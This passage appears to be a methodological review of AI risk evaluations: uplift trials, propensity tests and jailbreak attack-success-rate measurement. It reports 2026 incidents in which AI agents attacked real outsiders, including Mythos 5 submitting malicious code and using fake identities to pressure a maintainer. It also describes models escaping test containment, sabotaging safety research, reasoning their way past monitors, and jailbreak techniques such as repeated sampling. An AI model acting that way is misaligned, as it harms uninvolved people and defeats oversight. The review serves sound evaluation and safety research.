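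Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should stop aiming for statistical significance and instead record in detail where people get stuck and how the AI helps. In an early version of their study, volunteers repeatedly received instructions from a model to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Observations like this can explain a result, but someone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how large the effect is. Hong and colleagues' step-by-step records helped with both the explanation and the size of the effect, and their study had enough participants to put a rough upper limit on the benefit.

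### Novices at a computer

AI helps far more when the task is to write an answer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices questions and coding problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to 2025 models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. They describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. The novices with AI beat experts without it on three of four benchmarks, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

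The study was only partly randomised. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI, while most of the other 47 were given one task each, either with or without AI. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the AI users did not mention any difficulty with the models' safeguards, but this doesn't measure how many of their requests the safeguards should have blocked.

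The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar result for writing laboratory instructions to recover a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high (interval 2.8 to 7.9) for non-experts with AI as for a group using only the internet.

### Why the results differ

Models did even better when tested without novices. Zhang and colleagues cite a virology troubleshooting test on which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. The effect in the laboratory was much smaller than that score might have suggested.

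Some of the gap could be chance. If the institute's odds ratio of 4.7 applied to the 6.6% of Hong and colleagues' internet group who finished, about 25% of the AI group would be expected to finish, but the upper end of the laboratory trial's interval is 17%. With the low end of the institute's interval, the expected figure falls to 16%, so the two results are barely compatible, even before allowing for the difference in tasks.

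People often attribute the rest to hands-on skill, which no chatbot can supply. The laboratory trial fits this explanation poorly. Cell culture depends on careful handling and on judging cells by eye, yet more than half of the unaided novices managed it, and AI helped most clearly with this task. Much of the difficulty in the cloning task was choosing the right DNA fragments and materials, and AI users struggled because the models often recommended the wrong ones. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reexamined the participants' transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

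In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak go further and argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Seeing techniques demonstrated still seems to matter, though, since both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

Weak elicitation is a better-supported explanation. On one of Zhang and colleagues' molecular biology tests, models scored 49% on their own and novices using models scored 25%, so the novices were missing correct answers that the models could have given them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

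It is less clear that heavier use would have helped. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, while the UK AI Security Institute's own laboratory studies found that heavier users succeeded more often. Neither comparison randomised the amount of use, so other differences between people could explain the results. Diligent people may ask more questions and also work harder, and people may ask more questions because they are failing.

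User skill affects elicitation. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong. The eight-week limit may also have affected the result. The AI group was ahead at nearly every step when the trial ended, and a longer trial might have turned that lead into more completed workflows or given the internet group time to catch up.

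### Cyberattacks and the speed of progress

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a RAND trial commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted three simulated multi-step attacks. Half could use AI models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

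Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical training. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant, as expected for a trial this small. If 10% of unaided novices could complete the easiest attack, detecting a rise to 28% with 80% power would take 74 novices per group, and the trial had only about 78 people per group across all skill levels.

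Unlike the laboratory trial, this one left safeguards on. Half of the people with AI got refusals, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up requests. Someone who had removed the safeguards might have gained more from the AI.

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, an AI agent running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that required no knowledge of cybersecurity and stepped in only when a process hung. The participants in RAND's trial had worked with chatbots for up to eight hours and almost always failed the harder challenges.

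This retest had no human participants, but it is good evidence about what a novice could now do on these challenges, since the user only has to install the agent and type a simple request. The retest is weaker evidence about real attacks, because nobody was defending the practice systems. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to future tests, which would make them more expensive.

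Results from biology trials also go out of date. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. Newer models became available to participants partway through, as they would to real users, so the trial's estimate doesn't isolate the effect of any one model. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version instead, which gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of an older system.

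Vaccaro and colleagues propose using forecasts between trials. Researchers would use past trials to learn how uplift rises with benchmark scores, estimate a new model's uplift from its scores, and run a new trial when the estimate crosses a set limit. This is difficult because there are few trials to learn from, especially when the largest trials' results don't match benchmark scores. University of Virginia researchers now have a grant to study how benchmark scores relate to real laboratory capability, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

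### Fixing the attacker in advance

Companies' trials are hard to compare because each company chooses its own novices, tasks and definition of significant help. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), Amazon researchers and outside experts propose settling these choices before a trial starts. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

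The framework sets a minimum and maximum level of education for participants. In chemistry, for example, they must have passed at least one college-level course but not completed a degree in the subject. Everyone in an area gets the same target, weapon and attacker's backstory. In three areas the attacker is a lone extremist with $7,500, and in the nuclear scenario it is a smuggler with $75,000. Participants write an attack plan but never carry it out. Experts who don't know whether AI was involved then score each stage of the plan.

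One group plans with the model from the start and another plans without it. A third group plans without the model on the first day and revises the plan with it on the second. Comparing the groups estimates how much the model helps people create a plan, and comparing the third group's two versions estimates how much it helps them improve one. Uplift counts as material if at least one score rises in both comparisons by a statistically significant amount that is at least a tenth of its scale.

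Gupta and colleagues ran a trial of this kind with 527 participants and an unreleased model. Experts judged the model's instruction to be as good as a specialist teacher's for a share of the rated material that ranged from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. A test of the model's answers alone would therefore have suggested a risk in all four areas. Amazon changed the model's training and filters, and the model no longer crossed the threshold on a retest.

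No group revises its plan without the model, so the second-day improvement includes whatever people would have gained from another day's work. The decision rule partly protects against false alarms from this by requiring both comparisons to agree, but it could also fail to flag a model that is very good at creating plans and poor at improving them. In at least one area, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions.

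A threshold of a tenth of the scale can also hide a serious increase in the chance of a rare outcome. If a model raised the estimated chance of mass casualties from 2% to 11%, the rise of 9 percentage points would fall below the threshold, even though the chance had grown more than fivefold.

A laboratory could also pass by recruiting too few people. Small trials rarely produce significant differences, and the framework's criteria include no minimum sample size. Gupta and colleagues' correction for testing many scores makes significance even harder to reach, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such strict corrections can hide real risks. They propose an equivalence test instead, in which a developer claiming that a model is safe must show that any uplift is below a limit set in advance. A small trial would then fail to support the claim because its confidence interval would be too wide.

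The framework's profiles cover people with a little scientific education, so a company could follow it exactly and learn nothing about how much the model would help an expert. The experts also estimate whether a plan would work, and nobody can check those estimates by carrying the plan out. Gupta and colleagues expect the scoring rules and thresholds to need recalibrating as models improve, which will make results from different years harder to compare.

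Their study covers one model, tested by the company that built it. The framework has not yet been shown to make results comparable across laboratories. Testing that would require at least two laboratories to run it on the same model, each with its own participants and experts, and compare their conclusions.

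## Tests of a model's own tendencies, and evidence from real use

An uplift trial assumes a person who wants to do harm and an AI system that helps. When the threat is the model itself, as in *PropensityBench*, nobody intends harm, and the model is only trying to finish its task. A model that can break into a server is dangerous under this threat model only if it would do so without being asked.

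Evaluators study a model's own tendencies with propensity tests, which record what the model does when it has the chance to cause harm. Some advice for misuse tests doesn't apply here. In a misuse test, a red team pushes the model as hard as it can, because an attacker would. But if a propensity tester orders the model to do something harmful, the test measures obedience instead. The tester can only arrange the circumstances, for example by making the permitted way of doing the task slow or unavailable.

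The result of a propensity test depends heavily on the situations that the evaluators write. A model might take a forbidden shortcut in half the cases where its task is impossible but never when the task is easy. The measured rate is an average over those situations, and real users will bring a different mix.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents targeted real people or organisations that nobody had told them to attack, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well they could attack simulated computer networks. AISI wanted to know what a capable human attacker could do with the models, so it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6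 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The settings suited the attacker AISI had in mind, since a criminal has internet access and would look for ways around the filters. They also gave the model a chance to do harm of its own accord. AISI had accepted that risk with earlier models and admits it was slow to reconsider as models became more capable.

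Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given those settings. The settings explain how an attack could reach real people, but not fully why the model attacked. A mistake in the prompt made the exercise look unsolvable within its rules to some agents, but AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. This isn't a usable rate, because the nine runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

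Anthropic also found four incidents in its own records, all in hacking exercises built by one outside partner. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models broke into real systems. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers three of the incidents in depth, and the models went wrong in different ways:

- Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real.
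- An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and reached the wrong conclusion. It later noticed the mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic re-ran the exercise from earlier points, the model usually carried on.
- Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

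When Anthropic first disclosed these incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. One reason was an experiment that showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies were much more likely to read the output as coming from a real system than Mythos 5 had been during its task. This suggests that having a task to finish biased the model's reading of the evidence. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the copies saw none of the earlier context, including the false assurance that there was no internet access.

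### Replaying the incident

In a scripted scenario, evaluators fix the situation in advance so they can change one detail and see whether the behaviour changes. *PropensityBench* does this with deadlines and shortages. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did the same with AISI's own incident to find out whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known its target was a real person.

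A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues paused the record just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited the summary. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet was live. Mythos 5 then continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another AI program wrote the replies from websites and tools, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers also asked the model separately whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

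After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it kept attacking. With all 16 additions, it continued in all 25 runs, so its true rate in this situation is at least about 89%, with 95% confidence. Even when the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued in three of 25 runs. These counts include runs in which it only prepared an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a summary is an unusual place for such an instruction, so the model might be more likely to obey one from its user.

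A benchmark that asked Mythos 5 whether such an attack was acceptable would have missed the danger completely. Five other models also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. For three of them, the gap between answers and actions almost disappeared when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real instead of whether the attack would do harm. The gap therefore depends partly on how the question was worded, although it remained clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

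Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of responses, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also keep such files. In 12% of responses, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial world, although it really was 2026. Every faulty reason the researchers catalogued supported the conclusion that would let the model continue its task, which they call motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 gave more of these reasons than any other model tested, but that is weaker evidence about how the models differ, because a model that correctly answers that the maintainer is real doesn't need to give them.

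### Auditing many situations at once

A replay examines one situation in detail. To find out whether the behaviour was more widespread, Järviniemi and colleagues ran an automated audit, in which one AI model simulates many situations for another. An automated pipeline wrote descriptions of 100 hacking exercises, each with a permitted target. The tested model started each exercise with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. Anthropic's Opus 5 simulated the websites and tools using an auditing program called Petri, and also classified the results. The researchers recorded how far each model went, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code to one.

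| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
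| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had clean results, but only Opus 5.5's are reassuring about the model's tendencies. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go ahead. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when it ran out of room for text.

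The clean results are also limited by sample size. If Opus 5.5's 300 runs were independent, the upper bound on its true rate would be below 1%. But the runs were three attempts at each of the 100 exercises, and if the three attempts always had the same outcome, the bound would be 3%.

Anthropic tested the same tendency with a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and found much higher rates for some of these models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time, compared with 1% or less in AISI's audit. The two tests counted different actions as harmful, and an exercise with no permitted solution puts more pressure on the model, so neither figure can be treated as a model's true propensity. To estimate how often Opus 5 would attack outsiders in real use, we would also need to know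 how often real users give it impossible tasks.

### When a model recognises a test

A model's suspicions about its surroundings can distort a propensity test in either direction. A model that concludes its surroundings are simulated may attack because nobody can get hurt, so the test overstates how often it would attack in reality. If it concludes that it is being tested, it may behave well until the test ends, making the result look too good.

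Simulation may have inflated GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate. In 89% of runs, the model correctly wrote that its tool results were made up. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore hesitate to draw strong conclusions from the rate, though the attacks broke the rules of the exercise even if it was simulated.

Newer Anthropic models may have behaved better because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. Its successors raised it much more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct rather than better detection of tests.

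A simple calculation shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a model attacks in a proportion r of the runs in which it doesn't recognise the test, and never attacks when it does. If it recognises the test in a proportion a of all runs, the evaluators should expect to see attacks at a rate of

(1 − a)r

If a model recognises 90% of tests and never attacks in those, but attacks in 10% of the others, its measured attack rate would be only 1%. Its clean results would also be weaker evidence, because only about 30 of 300 runs would provide any information about unrecognised situations. If all 30 were clean, r could still be as high as 9.5%.

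Evaluators can't solve this by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test, because models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour. Mythos 5 suggested unprompted that it was in an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have suggested the answer in some cases, so the true rate of recognition is uncertain.

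Hiding the signs of a test is difficult too. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and tried to conceal who was running it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The same month, AISI published tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, but AISI couldn't rule out that awareness of the test had changed the models' behaviour.

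Before the 2026 incidents, evaluators had more reason to excuse a model that misbehaved after writing that it was in a simulation. In July, models wrote the same thing while attacking real systems. Models also make such statements during everyday work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that found them in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. They recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

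That is a sensible rule for deciding what to investigate, but evaluators can't use it to estimate how often the model would misbehave outside the simulation. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. Some of those runs might have ended differently on the real internet.

### Realism or containment

Live internet access avoids the problem of unconvincing simulations because the websites and people are real. It also puts people at risk who never agreed to take part. In AISI's incident, a cautious maintainer prevented the worst outcome, and AISI acknowledges that several cases came close to a worse outcome. A closed environment protects outsiders but gives the model more clues that it is in a test, such as missing websites or inconsistencies between services.

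Tests of a model's conduct can put outsiders at risk. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff during another organisation's alignment evaluation. The agents didn't get any private data.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after July. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, says that it could resume most testing after three changes:

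1. Internet access. AISI has tightened its controls on what agents can reach online, and its staff must now justify granting access instead of treating it as the default.
2. Monitoring. AISI now watches these tests as they run, so that it can flag or block actions outside the exercise. In July, the agents' activity began on the 25th, and general security monitoring flagged it only on the 28th.
3. Test design. Designers now assume that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and they limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the intended route to a solution works.

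The third change is right for a capability test, where an impossible task wastes the run and encourages the agent to look elsewhere. In a propensity test, an impossible task can be essential. Anthropic's earlier tests gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 showed. They had not included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and a mix of signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real, so Anthropic has added one to its pre-release tests.

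Developers have also tightened containment. Anthropic stopped external cyber tests of its unreleased models and resumed them about a month later with new safeguards, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes moving training and evaluation into offline environments.

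Isolation can fail, though. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. OpenAI has since used its strongest models to attack its new containment, and they found new paths to the internet and ways to escape hardened virtual machines. A developer that relies on containment therefore has to red-team it like any other safeguard.

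Replaying real records recovers some of the lost realism without endangering anyone. In AISI's replay, the simulated websites drew on information from the original incident, so the test designers didn't have to invent every detail. However, this method works only for situations that have already occurred, and a model can still recognise the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it did so too often.

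### What developers see in real use

Observing deployed systems avoids the problem of realism because the users and consequences are real. Developers can watch for misuse of their own services and report what they find. In November 2025, Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had thwarted what the company called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including scams, surveillance and biological misuse.

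These reports can reveal kinds of attacker that no benchmark writer had considered. They can also show how people combine an AI model with other tools over weeks of work, whereas most benchmarks test one request at a time. But published case studies are a poor substitute for the large collection of real attacks that Kaur found missing, because the company chooses them from the operations it detected.

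Case studies can't tell us how common misuse is, either. If N people use a service, a proportion m misuse it, and the developer detects a proportion d of those, the number of detected cases will be about

N × m × d

Suppose a developer detects 50 cases of misuse one year and 100 the next. Misuse may have become twice as common, but the number of users may have doubled instead, or better monitoring may have caught twice the share of cases. Comparing companies is harder still, because a developer that searches carefully and publishes everything will look worse than one that does neither, and because nobody can monitor copies of an open-weight model running on private computers.

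Public incident databases cover more developers, including those that publish no misuse reports, and they can include accidents as well as deliberate attacks. But they record an incident only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to AI and reports it. A chatbot's dangerous advice to one person may never become news, particularly outside the English-speaking world, and a burst of media interest can raise the count even if incidents have not become more common.

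### Searching the records

Developers can avoid some of these problems by searching the complete records of their own systems, because they know how many records they have. Even then, a search can miss incidents. Anthropic first looked through about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. An automated search had overlooked some relevant records, and Anthropic didn't find a fourth incident, from January 2026, until August, when it was preparing material for METR's independent investigation.

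Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

The incident rate should be calculated over runs in which a model had a hacking task, a working internet connection and no filters. There were far fewer of these than the 481 million records searched, most of which gave the model no comparable opportunity. Finding the four known incidents again is also a weak check on the search. A method that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and a method developed after those incidents may be better at finding them than at finding something new.

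The reviewer can also be misled. Anthropic tested several monitors on the three main incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. In AISI's replay, only 11% to 57% of the runs with attacks contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, depending on the model. A monitor that looks only for such reasoning would miss the rest, so it has to check the actions too.

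Records of ordinary use could improve propensity tests. AISI has studied what tasks AI agents now perform by analysing 177,000 tools built for them. Evaluators could use information like this to choose realistic goals and tools, and to give common situations more weight when averaging results. They would still need separate tests for rare situations that could cause severe harm.

### Open-world evaluations

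Sayash Kapoor and others proposed open-world evaluations in 2026 to study agents under more realistic conditions. An agent attempts a long, messy task in a real setting, and researchers examine the attempt closely instead of averaging a score over many short tasks. Unlike developers who wait for incident reports, the researchers choose the task and keep a full record. They can see whether the agent succeeded in an acceptable way, which an automatic score may miss, and notice problems that nobody had thought to measure.

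The method is better at discovering a problem than at measuring how often it occurs. A long task takes time to run and more time to study, so researchers can run only a few attempts. If an agent behaves well in all of ten attempts, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful behaviour is still 26%. The work is also hard to repeat because websites change and people respond differently the next time.

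Open-world evaluations also bring back the risk to outsiders. Researchers can reduce it by choosing tasks that need little access, watching the agent as it works and requiring a person to approve anything irreversible. But requiring approval changes what they are measuring, because an agent that stops for permission has fewer chances to do harm than one a customer leaves running overnight.

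## When two attack success rates can be compared

Anthropic's and AISI's rates of harmful behaviour for Opus 5, about 30% and 1%, came from tests too different to compare. Attack success rates have the same problem, and it is easier to miss because every paper uses the same name for its number. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) works out when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared.

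They start with an example from medicine. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors use these percentages to estimate the unknown survival rate among future patients, which is called the estimand. If the 65% measured two-year survival and the 40% measured three-year survival, the comparison would be invalid, however many patients took part.

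For a jailbreak, the estimand is the probability of achieving an attack goal under what they call a probabilistic threat model. It has three parts:

- Success criteria. These define which responses count as harmful, as an ideal expert would decide it.
- A distribution of goals. This covers which harmful requests attackers make, and how often they make each one.
- Conditions. These include the attacker's access, information and resources, and so the number of tries.

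An attack success rate is an average over goals, so it depends on how often each goal comes up. Defining one therefore requires specifying these frequencies, which an ordinary threat model can leave out.

A real test only approximates this model. The benchmark's requests replace the distribution of goals, and an automated judge usually replaces the ideal expert. Two rates can therefore be compared only if the quantities they are meant to estimate are worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and if the tests measure those quantities accurately, which they call measurement validity.

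### 392 samples against one

Their main example is a 2023 study by Huang and others that compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. GCG, the search guided by the model's internals, adds a string of characters to the request. The study reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

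Huang and others got the 89% by drawing 392 responses to each request, eight with each of 49 settings. A scoring model then picked the response that looked most harmful, and the judge decided whether it was a success. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of the search and judged a single response to the final prompt. The 89% is therefore a rough estimate of how often at least one of 392 responses is harmful, while the GCG figure estimates how often a single response is.

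If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98

An attack that almost always fails could therefore score 98% under the first rule. This doesn't prove GCG is the better attack. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 chances, for example by counting a success if any of 392 prompts generated during its search worked.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the study, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's word choices are). But the chance that at least one of the 49 responses succeeded rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed, but gave a small chance of success to others that had almost none.

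Suppose that out of 100 requests, 20 always succeed and 80 never do. The success rate is 20% whether the attacker gets one try or 49. If every request instead had a 20% chance of succeeding on each try, the success rate would still be 20% with one try, but with 49 tries practically all of the requests would succeed at least once.

Repeating a request is therefore a serious attack, and jailbreak studies should use it as a baseline. A 2024 study by Chu and others compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 tries but the unmodified requests only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best jailbreak scored 88% and the unmodified requests 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0 and got a success rate of 83%. Most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60% on this model.

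The 83% and 88% come from different judges, so they aren't strictly comparable either. A temperature of 2.0 is high enough to produce garbled text, which a judge may misclassify. Nguyen and colleagues tested repetition at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, using 50 requests to Llama 2 7B. When they sent each request once, the success rate was zero under all three of their judges. When they sent each one 100 times, it was 100% under the rule that looks for refusal phrases and 50% under a language model judge. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Repetition helps the attacker, but how much it helps depends heavily on the judge.

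### How many tries to count

The right number of tries depends on the attacker. Someone whose account will be closed after a few suspicious messages gets only a handful, while someone running downloaded weights can try as many times as their computing budget allows.

The number of attempts allowed can decide which attack looks better. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini with an attack that makes small random changes to a request. This attack succeeded less often than a rival, ADV-LLM, when each was allowed one attempt, but more often when each was allowed fifteen.

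For example, suppose a steady attack always works on 40% of goals and never on the rest, while a scattered attack has a 10% chance of working on any goal each time it is tried.

| What counts as success on a goal | Steady attack | Scattered attack |
|---|---|---|
| The only try succeeds | 40% | 10% |
| Any of 15 tries succeeds | 40% | 79% |
| Any of 50 tries succeeds | 40% | over 99% |
| All of 10 tries succeed | 40% | under 0.1% |

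*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the rule in the last row, which measures whether an attack works reliably. Counting any success is appropriate when the attacker needs only one harmful answer.

Papers don't always make clear which rule they used, and two papers can use the same name for different rules. Chu and others report a "Top-1" rate, which counts a goal as achieved if any variant of the attack achieves it. The paper that introduced GPTFuzzer, another jailbreak method, uses "Top-1" for the success rate of the single best prompt template across all goals. If ten templates each worked on a different tenth of the goals, the first rate would be 100% and the second 10%. Choosing the best template using the same goals that appear in the final score also tends to overstate how well it works on new goals.

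Feng and colleagues offer a way to estimate the success rate for many tries from a smaller test. They assume that the goals' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. If S(n) is the share of goals achieved within n tries, then for large numbers of tries

1 − S(N) ≈ [1 − S(n)] × (n/N)^α

The exponent α depends on how many goals have a very small chance of success, and evaluators estimate it from the number of successes on each goal. Suppose an attack achieves 60% of goals within 100 tries. Within 1,000 tries, it should achieve about 80% if α is 0.3, but only about 68% if α is 0.1.

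The forecasts for 1,000 tries, based on 100, were wrong by under two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Evaluators could use such a curve to compare two attacks at whatever number of tries suits their threat model. But the curve assumes that tries are independent and the attacker doesn't learn from failure, and evaluators would need to re-estimate α for each new set of goals, target model or judge.

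### "Harmful" requests that are harmless

Even with matching rules and equal numbers of tries, a rate is misleading if the test requests don't represent the intended goals. Chu and others wrote 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of them succeeded on the first try without a jailbreak, and in some categories more than 80% did.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. One in the adult content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would have clearly violated the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Several of the ten begin with "Can you", so a model could truthfully answer yes without writing any campaign material. Chu and others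 had reported a success rate above 80% for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban, but a rate based on these requests can't show that the models often broke the policy.

Harmless requests in a benchmark can also hide real differences between systems. Suppose 30% of the requests are harmless and every system answers them. A system that answers 10% of the harmful requests would score 37%, and one that answers 30% would score 51%. The second system answers three times as many harmful requests, but its score is only about 1.4 times as high. Wrongly refusing the harmless requests would lower a system's score and make it look safer.

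Comparisons between kinds of harm have a related problem, because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. If a model fails on 40% of requests about crime and 20% of requests about hate speech, the crime requests may be easier for an attacker. If both sets were samples of what real users ask, the comparison would show which kind of harmful request the model answers more often in practice, though not whether it has a deeper weakness in one area.

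### What judge errors do to a rate

Suppose an attack's true success rate is *a*. The judge correctly flags a share of the true successes, called the true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly flags a share of the failures, called the false positive rate (FPR). In n attempts there are *a*n true successes, of which the judge flags TPR × *a*n. It also flags FPR × (1 − *a*)n of the failures. Adding the two and dividing by n gives

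expected rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that are equally easy to attack, each with a true success rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from both, but its mistakes differ. The error rates below follow from the figures in their example:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
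| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Expected measured rate | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 |

System B looks 14 percentage points easier to attack, even though the same judge scored both systems and was equally accurate on each. Using the same judge therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. A fair comparison also doesn't always need identical procedures. For example, an evaluator testing a Canadian service for toxic speech would need different requests in English and French, but could apply one definition of toxicity to both.

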